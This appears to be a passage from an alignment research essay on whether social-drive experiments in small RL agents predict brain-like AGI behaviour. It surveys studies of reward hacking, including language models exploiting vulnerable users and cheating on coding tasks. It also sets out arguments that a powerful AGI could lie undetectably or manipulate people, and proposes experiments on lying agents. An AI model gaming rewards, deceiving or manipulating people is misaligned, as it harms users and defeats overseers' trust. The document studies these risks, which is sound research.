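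In a second experiment, the bird could plan any distance ahead but could not see the worm until it was standing on it. When rewarded only for eating, it ate about 0.000009 worms per step, far fewer than the 0.006 it would have eaten by moving at random. It ate the most, 0.075 per step, when the reward weighted novelty (0.989) much more heavily than eating (0.147).

The same could happen with a social drive. Suppose a researcher tunes the drive in a small, short-sighted agent and finds that it works best with a large reward for standing near the partner, because otherwise the agent wanders off and never learns that the partner needs food. An AGI would not need this help, and with the same reward function it might follow people around instead of doing something useful for them. So if one reward function works better than another in simulation, that may hold only for agents with similar foresight.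 Human drives raise the same concern, since evolution may have adjusted them to compensate for human limitations that an AGI would not share.

Deeper planning can also expose an existing flaw, as it did with the planners that looked 10 and 30 steps ahead in the toy world. Other kinds of capability can do the same. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) found that more capable agents often exploit flawed rewards more, and *SpecBench* (2026) reports that the gap between coding agents' measured and real performance widens as the agents get more steps to work with.

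A planner can partly make up for a short search by adding a learned estimate of the reward that will come afterwards. If the estimate is accurate and the planner considers every possibility up to that point, the correction is complete. A planner that looked 10 steps ahead in the toy world would then start freezing faces too. *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents* proves that changing the reward function can do everything that adding such an estimate can do, and more. The estimate depends only on where a plan ends, while a reward can also depend on how the agent gets there. For example, if two plans both end with a well-fed partner but one involves forcing it to eat, the estimate is the same for both, but a reward can penalize the forcing.

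Longer planning also gives errors in the world model more chance to matter. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it makes one course of action look better than another when the reverse is true. It proves that exploitability is essentially unavoidable when an agent has many possible courses of action, though under a looser definition of exploitability the agent is safe within some planning horizon. In the toy world, a planner might wrongly believe that some other sequence of 12 actions freezes faces. It would perform that sequence, get no reward and leave the partner hungry until it corrected its model. A simulated planner with a poor world model could therefore make a drive look worse than it is.

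### How people learn new games

All the planners in the toy example already had the freezing mechanism in their models. Sorg's bird could never have worked it out, because its model predicted that any untried action would change nothing. People are much better at guessing what an untried action will do.

*Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) examines why people usually learn a new video game in minutes, while the deep RL agents of the time needed vastly more experience. It proposes that people form a theory of what kinds of object the game contains, how they move and what happens when they touch. The researchers built an agent called EMPA that does the same. It writes its theory as a small program, runs the program to simulate what could happen, and plans both how to win and how to test the uncertain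 parts of the theory. Across 90 Atari-style games, EMPA learned about as quickly as people did.

Some evidence suggests that the brain works similarly. Tomov, Tsividis and colleagues (2023), in *The Neural Architecture of Theory-Based Reinforcement Learning*, scanned people's brains as they learned games of this type. They found activity in the prefrontal cortex that matched the content of such theories, and activity there and in visual areas when the theories changed.

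These studies leave open whether neural networks can learn in this way. EMPA started with human-like assumptions about objects and other agents, while the deep RL agents started each game with no knowledge. After training in many worlds, Simmons-Edler's agents learned their way around a new one within a single life, using only their memory. This was a much narrower skill, though, because the rules stayed the same and only the map changed.

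For a social drive, a theory changes how an agent finds exploits. A habit-based agent has to perform all 12 actions in the right order by chance. A person who noticed that the partner's face had a locking mechanism, and who had seen locks elsewhere, might think of the trick without any random tries. The 0.4 per cent chance reflects how hard the exploit is for a habit-based agent to find, so it would be a very poor estimate for a brain-like AGI. An agent with theories could also be better at helping than the simple agents. For instance, it could work out that a partner who has stopped eating is ill, even if no partner in its training was ill.

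### Plans without step-by-step simulation

Adding a standard planner to a simulated agent would not make it plan like a brain. Most planners simulate the future one step at a time, and Byrnes and Millidge both think this process is not built into the brain.

In Byrnes's account, a plan can be a single thought, such as "I'll go to the gym". The thought involves most of the cortex, so a person cannot fully think two such thoughts at once. They think of the gym, then of a café, and the brain implicitly compares how good each thought seems. If the second seems worse, the brain drops it and the first can return. Byrnes believes other vertebrates do the same. As support, he cites recordings of rats pausing at a fork in a maze, in which their brain activity represented first one path and then the other.

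Planning depth is hard to compare between the toy-world planner and a person. The planner had to look well beyond 10 steps before freezing the face became the better choice. A person could simply think "if I freeze her face, she'll smile all day" and see the benefit at once, however many steps it took. But a person can only choose among plans that come to mind, while an exhaustive search would also find a strange sequence of actions that no person would think of.

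Brains may also score plans in a way that lies between the reward function and learned values. In Byrnes's model, a learned predictor estimates how good a thought is, but innate circuits can override the estimate. His example is the Dead Sea salt experiment, in which rats had learned that a signal came before an unpleasantly salty taste, so their learned value for the signal should have been low. When they became short of salt, they were drawn to the signal immediately, although they had never enjoyed the taste. Byrnes attributes this to another predictor, which predicted salt, and an innate circuit, which scored that prediction highly because the body needed salt.

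This mechanism could make an AGI with a simple smile drive more dangerous than Turner's argument implies. The AGI might have learned to value feeding people but not freezing their faces into smiles. But when it first thought of freezing a face, a predictor might forecast a smile, and an innate circuit might evaluate the plan positively before the AGI had ever tried it.

With a better drive, the same mechanism could protect people. If the AGI had Byrnes's Sympathy Reward and understood that the person behind the frozen smile was hungry and frightened, it would find the thought of the plan unpleasant. The richer its world model, the more accurately it would foresee that suffering. A small agent that recognises only the shape of a mouth would have no such reaction. A simulation without planning and understanding could therefore make a crude drive look safer than it would be in an AGI, and a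 sophisticated one look less safe.

### Adding a planner to a trained agent

To measure the effect of planning by itself, researchers could train actor-critic agents in the toy world until they reliably bring food, and then stop all learning. Separately, they would train a world model on recordings that include the freezing sequence but no rewards. Each trained agent would then face the same partner under four conditions:

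1. The actor chooses by habit, as in most existing experiments.
2. A planner uses the world model and scores plans with the reward function.
3. A planner uses the same world model and scores plans with the agent's critic.
4. A planner uses the critic, but an innate circuit can override it when the world model predicts a smile, roughly as in Byrnes's theory.

Everything else would be identical, including each agent's history. The researchers would record what each agent did in its first episode, before it could learn from any reward for freezing. They would then switch learning back on and see how quickly each agent's behaviour changed. They would also vary the planning depth from 10 to 40 steps, and repeat the experiment with a reward based on the partner's true energy, which a frozen smile cannot increase.

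If the agents fed the partner in all four conditions with both rewards, planning would be a much smaller obstacle to transfer than it now appears. If they all fed the partner when the reward depended on its energy, but the planners froze its face when the reward depended on smiles, trials with habit-based agents would be misleading mainly when the reward was flawed. Researchers could then use planners to check a reward specification for flaws before trusting any encouraging result. The third condition would test Turner's view most directly. If some agents froze the face and others did not, researchers could use classifiers like those of Bush's team to see whether each critic responded to the smile or to the feeding, and whether this predicted the agent's choice.

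A harder version would leave the freezing sequence out of the recordings and put clues in the world instead, such as a visible lock on the partner's face and similar locks on doors. A theory-building agent like EMPA could play this version, and so could people paid for each smile. People's moral feelings would affect their choices, so those choices would not show what a smile drive alone produces. But the time they took to notice the trick would show how much sooner a brain can find such a flaw than today's simulated agents can.

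## Whether small networks and short training predict large ones

Even with a planner and a good world model, a simulated agent would be far smaller than a human-level learner. When researchers enlarge RL agents or train them for longer, some quantities change smoothly and others change abruptly. A small trial is useful for predicting a large learner's behaviour only if the behaviour that matters changes smoothly.

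### The gap in size and training

Jaques's agents had a memory layer of 128 units fed by a layer of 32. In the standard design (an LSTM), such a layer has 4 × 128 × (32 + 128 + 1), or about 82,000, adjustable numbers. Yoshida and Man's memory layers were smaller still. Estimates usually put the number of synapses (connections between neurons) in a human brain at around 100 trillion, which is more than a billion for each adjustable number in Jaques's memory layer.

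The gap in training is narrower. Yoshida and Man's longest runs lasted 20 million steps, while a person's first twenty years last about 630 million seconds, roughly 30 times as many. But *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) reports training agents on the video game *Dota 2* for up to 82.6 billion steps, about 130 times the number of seconds in twenty years.

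Both comparisons are rough. One number may not be enough to describe a synapse, and many synapses may have nothing to do with social behaviour. An artificial network can also use the same parameter many times in a single step, so Hilton and colleagues suggest that computation per step may be a better measure of size than the number of parameters. As for time, a person sleeps through about a third of those seconds, but can make several decisions in a waking second and sees far more in it than an agent sees in one step of a grid world.

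People also learn more from the same experience. In the shooting game *StarPilot*, slowed down for human players, a person can score about 20 after a few episodes. Hilton and colleagues estimate that even an infinitely wide network would need 18 million steps to match that, around 10,000 times as many as the person needs. They call this comparison unfair because people already know how to recognise objects. In *Dota 2*, where the agent receives a structured description of the scene, they estimate that it needs 100 to 1,000 times as much experience as a person. At these ratios, Yoshida and Man's 20 million steps may correspond to only a few hours or days of human practice.

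In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes plans for a scenario in which brain-like AGI needs far less computing power than most people imagine, so developers can train new versions quickly. They could then run full-scale trials instead of extrapolating from small ones, but each trial would involve a dangerous system.

### What scaling laws predict

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to small training runs, that predicts the results of larger ones. Such formulas work well for language models, whose prediction error falls smoothly as they grow. Game scores rise less smoothly. In *StarPilot*, an agent has to learn to aim and dodge before it can score 5 or 10, but then needs little extra skill to score 15 or 20.

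Hilton and colleagues dealt with this by replacing the score with "intrinsic performance", the least computation that any network in the same family needs to reach that score. They varied the size of the networks by a factor of 512 in three simple games, and varied the width of the memory layer from 8 to 4,096 units in *Dota 2*. After an initial period of training, the results fitted

I^(−β) = (N₀/N)^a + (E₀/E)^b

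where I is intrinsic performance, N is the number of parameters and E is the number of steps of experience. The other letters are constants, which differ from game to game. Suppose a and b are both 0.5, which makes β 0.25, and each term on the right is 0.1. Then I is 0.2⁻⁴, or 625. Quadrupling the network alone halves the first term and raises I to about 1,975. Quadrupling the experience as well raises I to 10,000.

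The formula can predict how much experience a larger network needs to reach a score that some agent has already reached. It cannot predict higher scores, because intrinsic performance is defined by the computation that earlier agents used. Hilton and colleagues could avoid this limit in CoinRun, where the ratio of failures to successes fell smoothly as computation increased. In the easy version, ten times as much computation cut this ratio by a factor of about 2.5, so an agent that failed once for every 10 successes would then fail once for every 25.

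In CoinRun, Langosco's agents sought the end of the level rather than the coin. Both goals produced the same successes in training, so an accurate prediction of the agents' success would not have revealed which one they sought.

Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, studied agents that learn the value of each action, mostly in simulated robot tasks. Such agents store their experience and can learn from it repeatedly. The amount of experience they needed to reach a chosen score followed the formula

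experience needed = minimum + (c/σ)^d

where σ is the number of learning updates per step of new experience, and c and d are constants. For illustration, if the minimum is 100,000 steps, c is 200,000 and d is 1, an agent needs 300,000 steps at one update per step and 150,000 at four. The formula held for values of σ outside the range used to fit it. Rybkin and colleagues kept the size of the network constant, though, so their result is about more training and says nothing about bigger brains. Size had been a problem for this type of agent. *Stop Regressing* (2024) notes that simply adding parameters could make value-based agents worse, and reports that a different way of training the value function helped.

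The most direct test of extrapolation is in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, October 2026). The researchers fitted their formulas to model-free agents trained with 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations, then trained others with 10 and 100 times the top of that range. The agents played *StarPilot* and *Craftax*, a survival game with a series of dungeon levels. They measured skill with Elo ratings, as in chess. Two agents played the same levels, and the higher score counted as a win. At 100 times the computation, the predicted ratings were about 80 points too high in both games, an error of about 11 percentage points in the chance of winning. Predictions of the average score were much worse, and in *Craftax* the formula for the score did not fit even the small runs.

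Some of the *Craftax* agents also changed their behaviour in a way that couldn't be seen from their rising scores. With little training, they earned most of their reward by fighting enemies. With about three times as much, they learned to find the dungeon, which earned more, and largely stopped fighting, although fighting still earned points. For a while, smaller networks did better than larger ones. Zheng and colleagues suspect that extra size didn't help because the agents reused the capacity they had devoted to fighting, and that smaller networks got through more experience with the same amount of computation. If the skill the agents dropped had been feeding a partner, their scores would still have risen even though the partner went hungry.

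### Sudden changes in behaviour

Pan and colleagues looked for such changes by training agents on flawed rewards and recording a second, "true" reward that the agents never received. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulations: road traffic, an epidemic, insulin treatment and the Atari game *Riverraid*. Their largest networks had between 100 and 10,000 times as many parameters as their smallest, depending on the simulation.

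In one traffic task, the agent controlled cars joining a motorway. The designers wanted short journeys but rewarded a high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, slowing the other traffic slightly. Larger ones kept their cars stopped on the slip road. This raised the average speed because the many cars on the motorway could drive faster, but the stopped cars never completed their journeys.

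Larger networks lowered the true reward in five of the nine tasks, and in four of those the drop was abrupt. They did not lower it in the other tasks. In *Riverraid*, for example, Pan's team rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and larger networks flew better and also scored more points in the ordinary game. Longer training could also lower the true reward. With another flawed reward for *Riverraid*, the true reward at first rose along with the flawed one, then fell.

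It is hard to tell how abrupt the four drops were. The team released only 10 to 23 trained agents per task, counting those left after unclear cases were removed, and with so few points a steep slope can look like a jump. The merging cars do show a difference in kind, though, because a car either joins the motorway or doesn't.

A jump in behaviour does not require a jump in ability. Suppose the agent in the toy world with the smiling partner knows the hidden sequence but sometimes makes mistakes, getting each of the 12 actions right with probability q. It can bring food for the whole episode and earn 50 points. Or it can try the sequence once, earning 88 points if it succeeds and 40 if it fails and has to spend the remaining 88 steps bringing food. Trying earns an average of

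40 + 48 × q¹²

which is more than 50 once q passes about 0.877.

| Chance of getting each action right | Better choice | Average points | Average meals for the partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | Bring food | 50 | 10 |
| 0.87 | Bring food | 50 | 10 |
| 0.88 | Try the sequence | 50.4 | 6.3 |
| 0.95 | Try the sequence | 65.9 | 3.7 |
| 0.99 | Try the sequence | 82.5 | 0.9 |

Between 0.87 and 0.88, the agent's score barely changes, but the partner loses more than a third of its meals. A researcher who tested only agents below the threshold would see the partner get ten meals every time, with no downward trend to extrapolate.

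Pan's team tried to detect such switches by comparing an agent's actions with those of a smaller agent that people had judged acceptable. In the merging task, the smaller agent had a single hidden layer of four units. Two of the three detectors did little better than guessing on that task, and no detector worked well on every task.

Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, found that making networks deeper often improved performance abruptly. Most RL researchers use networks of two to five layers, but Wang's team used from 4 to 1,024 to train simulated bodies to reach specified positions. A humanoid with 4 layers fell or threw itself towards the target, while one with 16 walked upright. When a wall stood in the way, a humanoid with 64 layers struggled and collapsed, but one with 256 learned to vault over it. The depth at which performance jumped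 ranged from 8 layers in one maze to 64 in another.

Depth also changed what the agents valued. In a maze where the agent first had to move away from its target, a 4-layer critic gave high values to places close to the target in a straight line, even on the wrong side of a wall. A 64-layer critic with the same training objective gave high values along the actual route. Similarly, a small critic might value a partner's smile because it cannot represent the partner's needs, while a larger one might learn to value meeting those needs. Greater size could therefore improve a drive's effects as well as worsen them.

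Wang's team tested whether deep networks did better because they could represent more or because they explored more. They trained a deep and a shallow network on experience gathered by a third agent, the "collector". The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the collector was deep, but both did badly when the collector was shallow. A large network therefore needs suitable experience before its size makes a difference, and results from training one on recordings of small agents would understate its ability.

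These jumps may depend on the algorithm. Agents trained by standard temporal-difference methods in the same tasks gained nothing beyond 4 layers, and some got worse. Wang's method also gained little from depth when it learned from a fixed set of recordings. Wang and colleagues show that new behaviour can appear suddenly with size, but we can't use their critical depths to predict where it would appear in a brain-like learner.

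### Reinforcement learning on language models

The largest networks that now learn by RL are language models. Researchers have recently published many experiments on models with up to 32 billion parameters, still about 3,000 times fewer than the number of synapses in a brain. Most of these experiments concern specification gaming, usually under the name "reward hacking".

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) comes closest to testing a social drive. Its experiments rewarded 11 chat models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, for satisfying simulated users. Half of the users were happier with harmful answers, such as encouragement to start smoking to stay thin. A model could please such a user without doing the user any good, as with the partner whose smile earns points. It could also earn a high reward by giving good advice in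 a friendlier or more personal way.

Larger models were less likely to exploit the vulnerable users when playing a therapist. The rank correlation between size and exploitation was −0.84, where −1 would mean that every larger model exploited users less. But the correlation was +0.81 when the models gave general advice and +0.72 when they answered political questions. Eshuijs and colleagues traced the reversal to details such as the model's assigned role and whether it had to infer a user's weakness from how the user wrote. A researcher who had tested only the therapist setting would have wrongly expected larger models to exploit users less in the other two.

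Other experiments disagree in the same way:

- In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the rate of reward hacking on safety questions about images fell from 25.5 per cent at 2 billion parameters to 11.9 per cent at 32 billion, using the better of two reward designs.
- In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models answered medical questions for a weak automatic grader. At the start, a panel of other graders rejected about 39 per cent of the points that the weak grader had newly awarded. The figure rose by about 25 percentage points during training, whether the model had 7, 14 or 32 billion parameters.
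- In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), a measure of reward hacking in coding tasks was 0.48 for a model with 7 billion parameters and 0.65 for one with 14 billion.

Pan found that larger agents exploit flawed rewards more, but the effect of size varies by task. It probably depends on whether the extra ability makes the exploit or the intended solution easier to reach.

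Short training runs can also mislead. In one of Eshuijs's models, with 4 billion parameters, exploitation did not increase during the first half of training, then rose sharply. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that models began to cheat on programming puzzles at about the time their real performance stopped improving or began to fall. Researchers who stopped training before then would have seen models that solved the puzzles honestly.

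Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested language models in grid worlds designed for deep RL agents. In a boat race, GPT-5-mini stepped on and off one rewarding square instead of completing laps, much as the agent in *Coast Runners* did. They then trained smaller models with RL. From 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, training raised the models' reward but did not improve a hidden safety score. They think the models were competent enough at the start to settle on an easy source of reward before exploring enough to find the safe behaviour. In the toy world, limited exploration had instead kept the agent from finding the harmful option.

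The same study shows why researchers should explain good behaviour before extrapolating from it. One large model scored well for not resisting shutdown, but only because it misidentified the shutdown square as an object to collect.

Byrnes thinks language models learn mainly by imitation, which is a reason to doubt that any of this predicts how brain-like AGI would behave. He defends this view in *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (July 2026). He argues that an hour of compute spent on RL conveys orders of magnitude less information than an hour spent on imitation, and he guesses that RL takes about 20 per cent of training compute. He contrasts language models with AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go from scratch and surpassed centuries of human knowledge in training runs of up to 72 hours. Brain-like AGI, as he imagines it, would also learn this way.

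A commenter objected that the amount of information is a poor measure of importance, because a model's goals might take very little information to describe and RL might change those goals. Byrnes called this a reasonable view overall, but answered that imitation shapes goals too. For example, a model that has only imitated people will continue "I'm cold" with a plan to put on a coat, and if it can use tools, it can act on that plan.

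If Byrnes is right, the good results from language models are less likely to carry over than the bad ones. The larger models in the therapist setting may have resisted exploitation because of what they had learned from human text and earlier safety training. Eshuijs and colleagues found that this starting point protects a model when it learns only from its own answers, because it rarely produces harmful ones. A brain-like AGI that started with an untrained network would lack this protection. The bad results are harder to dismiss. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares DeepSeek-V3 with the related model DeepSeek-R1-Zero and associates the latter's additional RL with substantially more reward hacking. Byrnes considers it a bad sign that a comparatively small amount of RL already causes obvious problems of this kind.

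### Partners who are not equals

A simulated agent usually learns alongside partners much like itself, as Yoshida and Man's agents did in the open field. An AGI, however, might be able to deceive people with no chance of being caught, or change what they want. Making the agent's network larger does not test how it would behave with such an advantage if its partners' networks grow equally, or if it would gain nothing in the simulation by outwitting them.

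In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes presents an argument between a pessimist and an optimist about whether the honesty and helpfulness that come from Approval Reward would survive in an AGI with overwhelming power.

The pessimist starts from the theory that people mostly seek prestige, and argues that an AGI with that motive would brainwash people into admiring it, then alter their brains so they could admire it more. The pessimist also cites Byrnes's own honesty. When Byrnes is tempted to say something untrue, he imagines being caught and feeling ashamed, which stops him because being caught is at least slightly plausible. A sufficiently capable AGI could find lies that nobody could possibly detect, and nothing would stop it from telling them. On this view, approval produces cooperation only among people of similar power, who can catch and shame one another.

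The optimist answers that approval also leads to pride, which works differently. People can care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, without trying to brainwash the character. Byrnes worries about being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't mind, yet he is hardly bothered by disagreeing with people in public when he is confident he is right, even though they may think less of him. The optimist concludes that Byrnes mainly wants to protect his picture of himself as honest and correct. The optimist concedes that fear of discovery would be useless by itself, since a ruthless AGI would wait until it had a good enough plan.

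The pessimist replies that pride may still need occasional real approval, since people can go badly wrong in isolation or with unchecked power over others. The optimist cites Lee Kuan Yew, who held great power in Singapore for 30 years and, in Byrnes's view, stayed fairly sane and humble.

Byrnes himself concludes that such pride can last if it forms in the right way. He distinguishes two routes, using the example of a man named Bob who becomes proud of his knowledge of wine. Bob may take up wine because people he admires love it, or he may love wine first and then come to admire others who do. Byrnes trusts the second route more for AGI. An AGI that starts from a wish for someone's approval will probably learn to seem honest before it learns to be honest, because seeming honest produces the immediate reaction. He hopes that an AGI with an innate dislike of confusion could instead come to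 take pride in finding and sharing the truth.

The evidence on both sides is introspection and anecdote. Lee is a weak example, as Byrnes partly admits, because his power was never absolute, and no ruler has had an AGI's possible advantage in intelligence over everyone else. The pessimist's account of fear does make a clear prediction, however. If a lie gains an agent g points, discovery costs it L points and the chance of discovery is p, lying earns

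g − p × L − h

where h is whatever the agent loses by lying even if nobody finds out. Suppose g is 1, L is 50 and h is 0. Lying costs the agent 4 points on average when the chance of discovery is 10 per cent, and gains it half a point when the chance is 1 per cent. The switch comes at 2 per cent. If h is 2, lying never pays, even when discovery is impossible. Among equals who catch one lie in ten, the fearful agent and the proud one would both be honest, so a trial with equal partners could not tell them apart.

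### Scaling the agent and its partner separately

One experiment could test network size, training length and power together. An agent looks after a food store that its partner cannot see into, and reports how full it is. The partner shows approval when the report is good. Filling the store takes work, so the agent can save effort by lying. The partner can sometimes check the store, and strongly disapproves if it finds a lie.

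Researchers would train agents with 10,000 to a billion parameters, varying the size of the partner independently, and would also vary the length of training. Some agents would earn reward only for approval. Others would also lose a little reward whenever their report contradicted their internal prediction of what was in the store, as a crude substitute for pride in honesty. Wang's collector experiment shows that large networks need suitable experience, so half the agents of each size would first see recordings that included successful lies.

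The researchers would fit curves to the agents with up to 10 million parameters and publish predictions for those with 100 million and a billion, as Zheng's team did for skill. They would use many seeds and make separate predictions for reward, the number of false reports and the amount of food in the store.

If results from small agents predicted both the honesty and the reward of large ones, size would be less of an obstacle to transfer than Pan's results suggest. If they predicted only the reward, a social drive that worked in a small agent would need testing again at every larger size. The agents with unequal partners would show whether honesty fails at a particular chance of discovery, as the pessimist expects. If that point did not vary with size, researchers could study part of the problem of power with little compute, by giving a small agent a partner that can never check. They would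 still need large agents to find out whether greater ability leads to new methods, such as manipulating the partner into approving of an empty store. Even the largest network would have about 100,000 times fewer parameters than a brain has synapses, so there could still be a threshold at some larger size.
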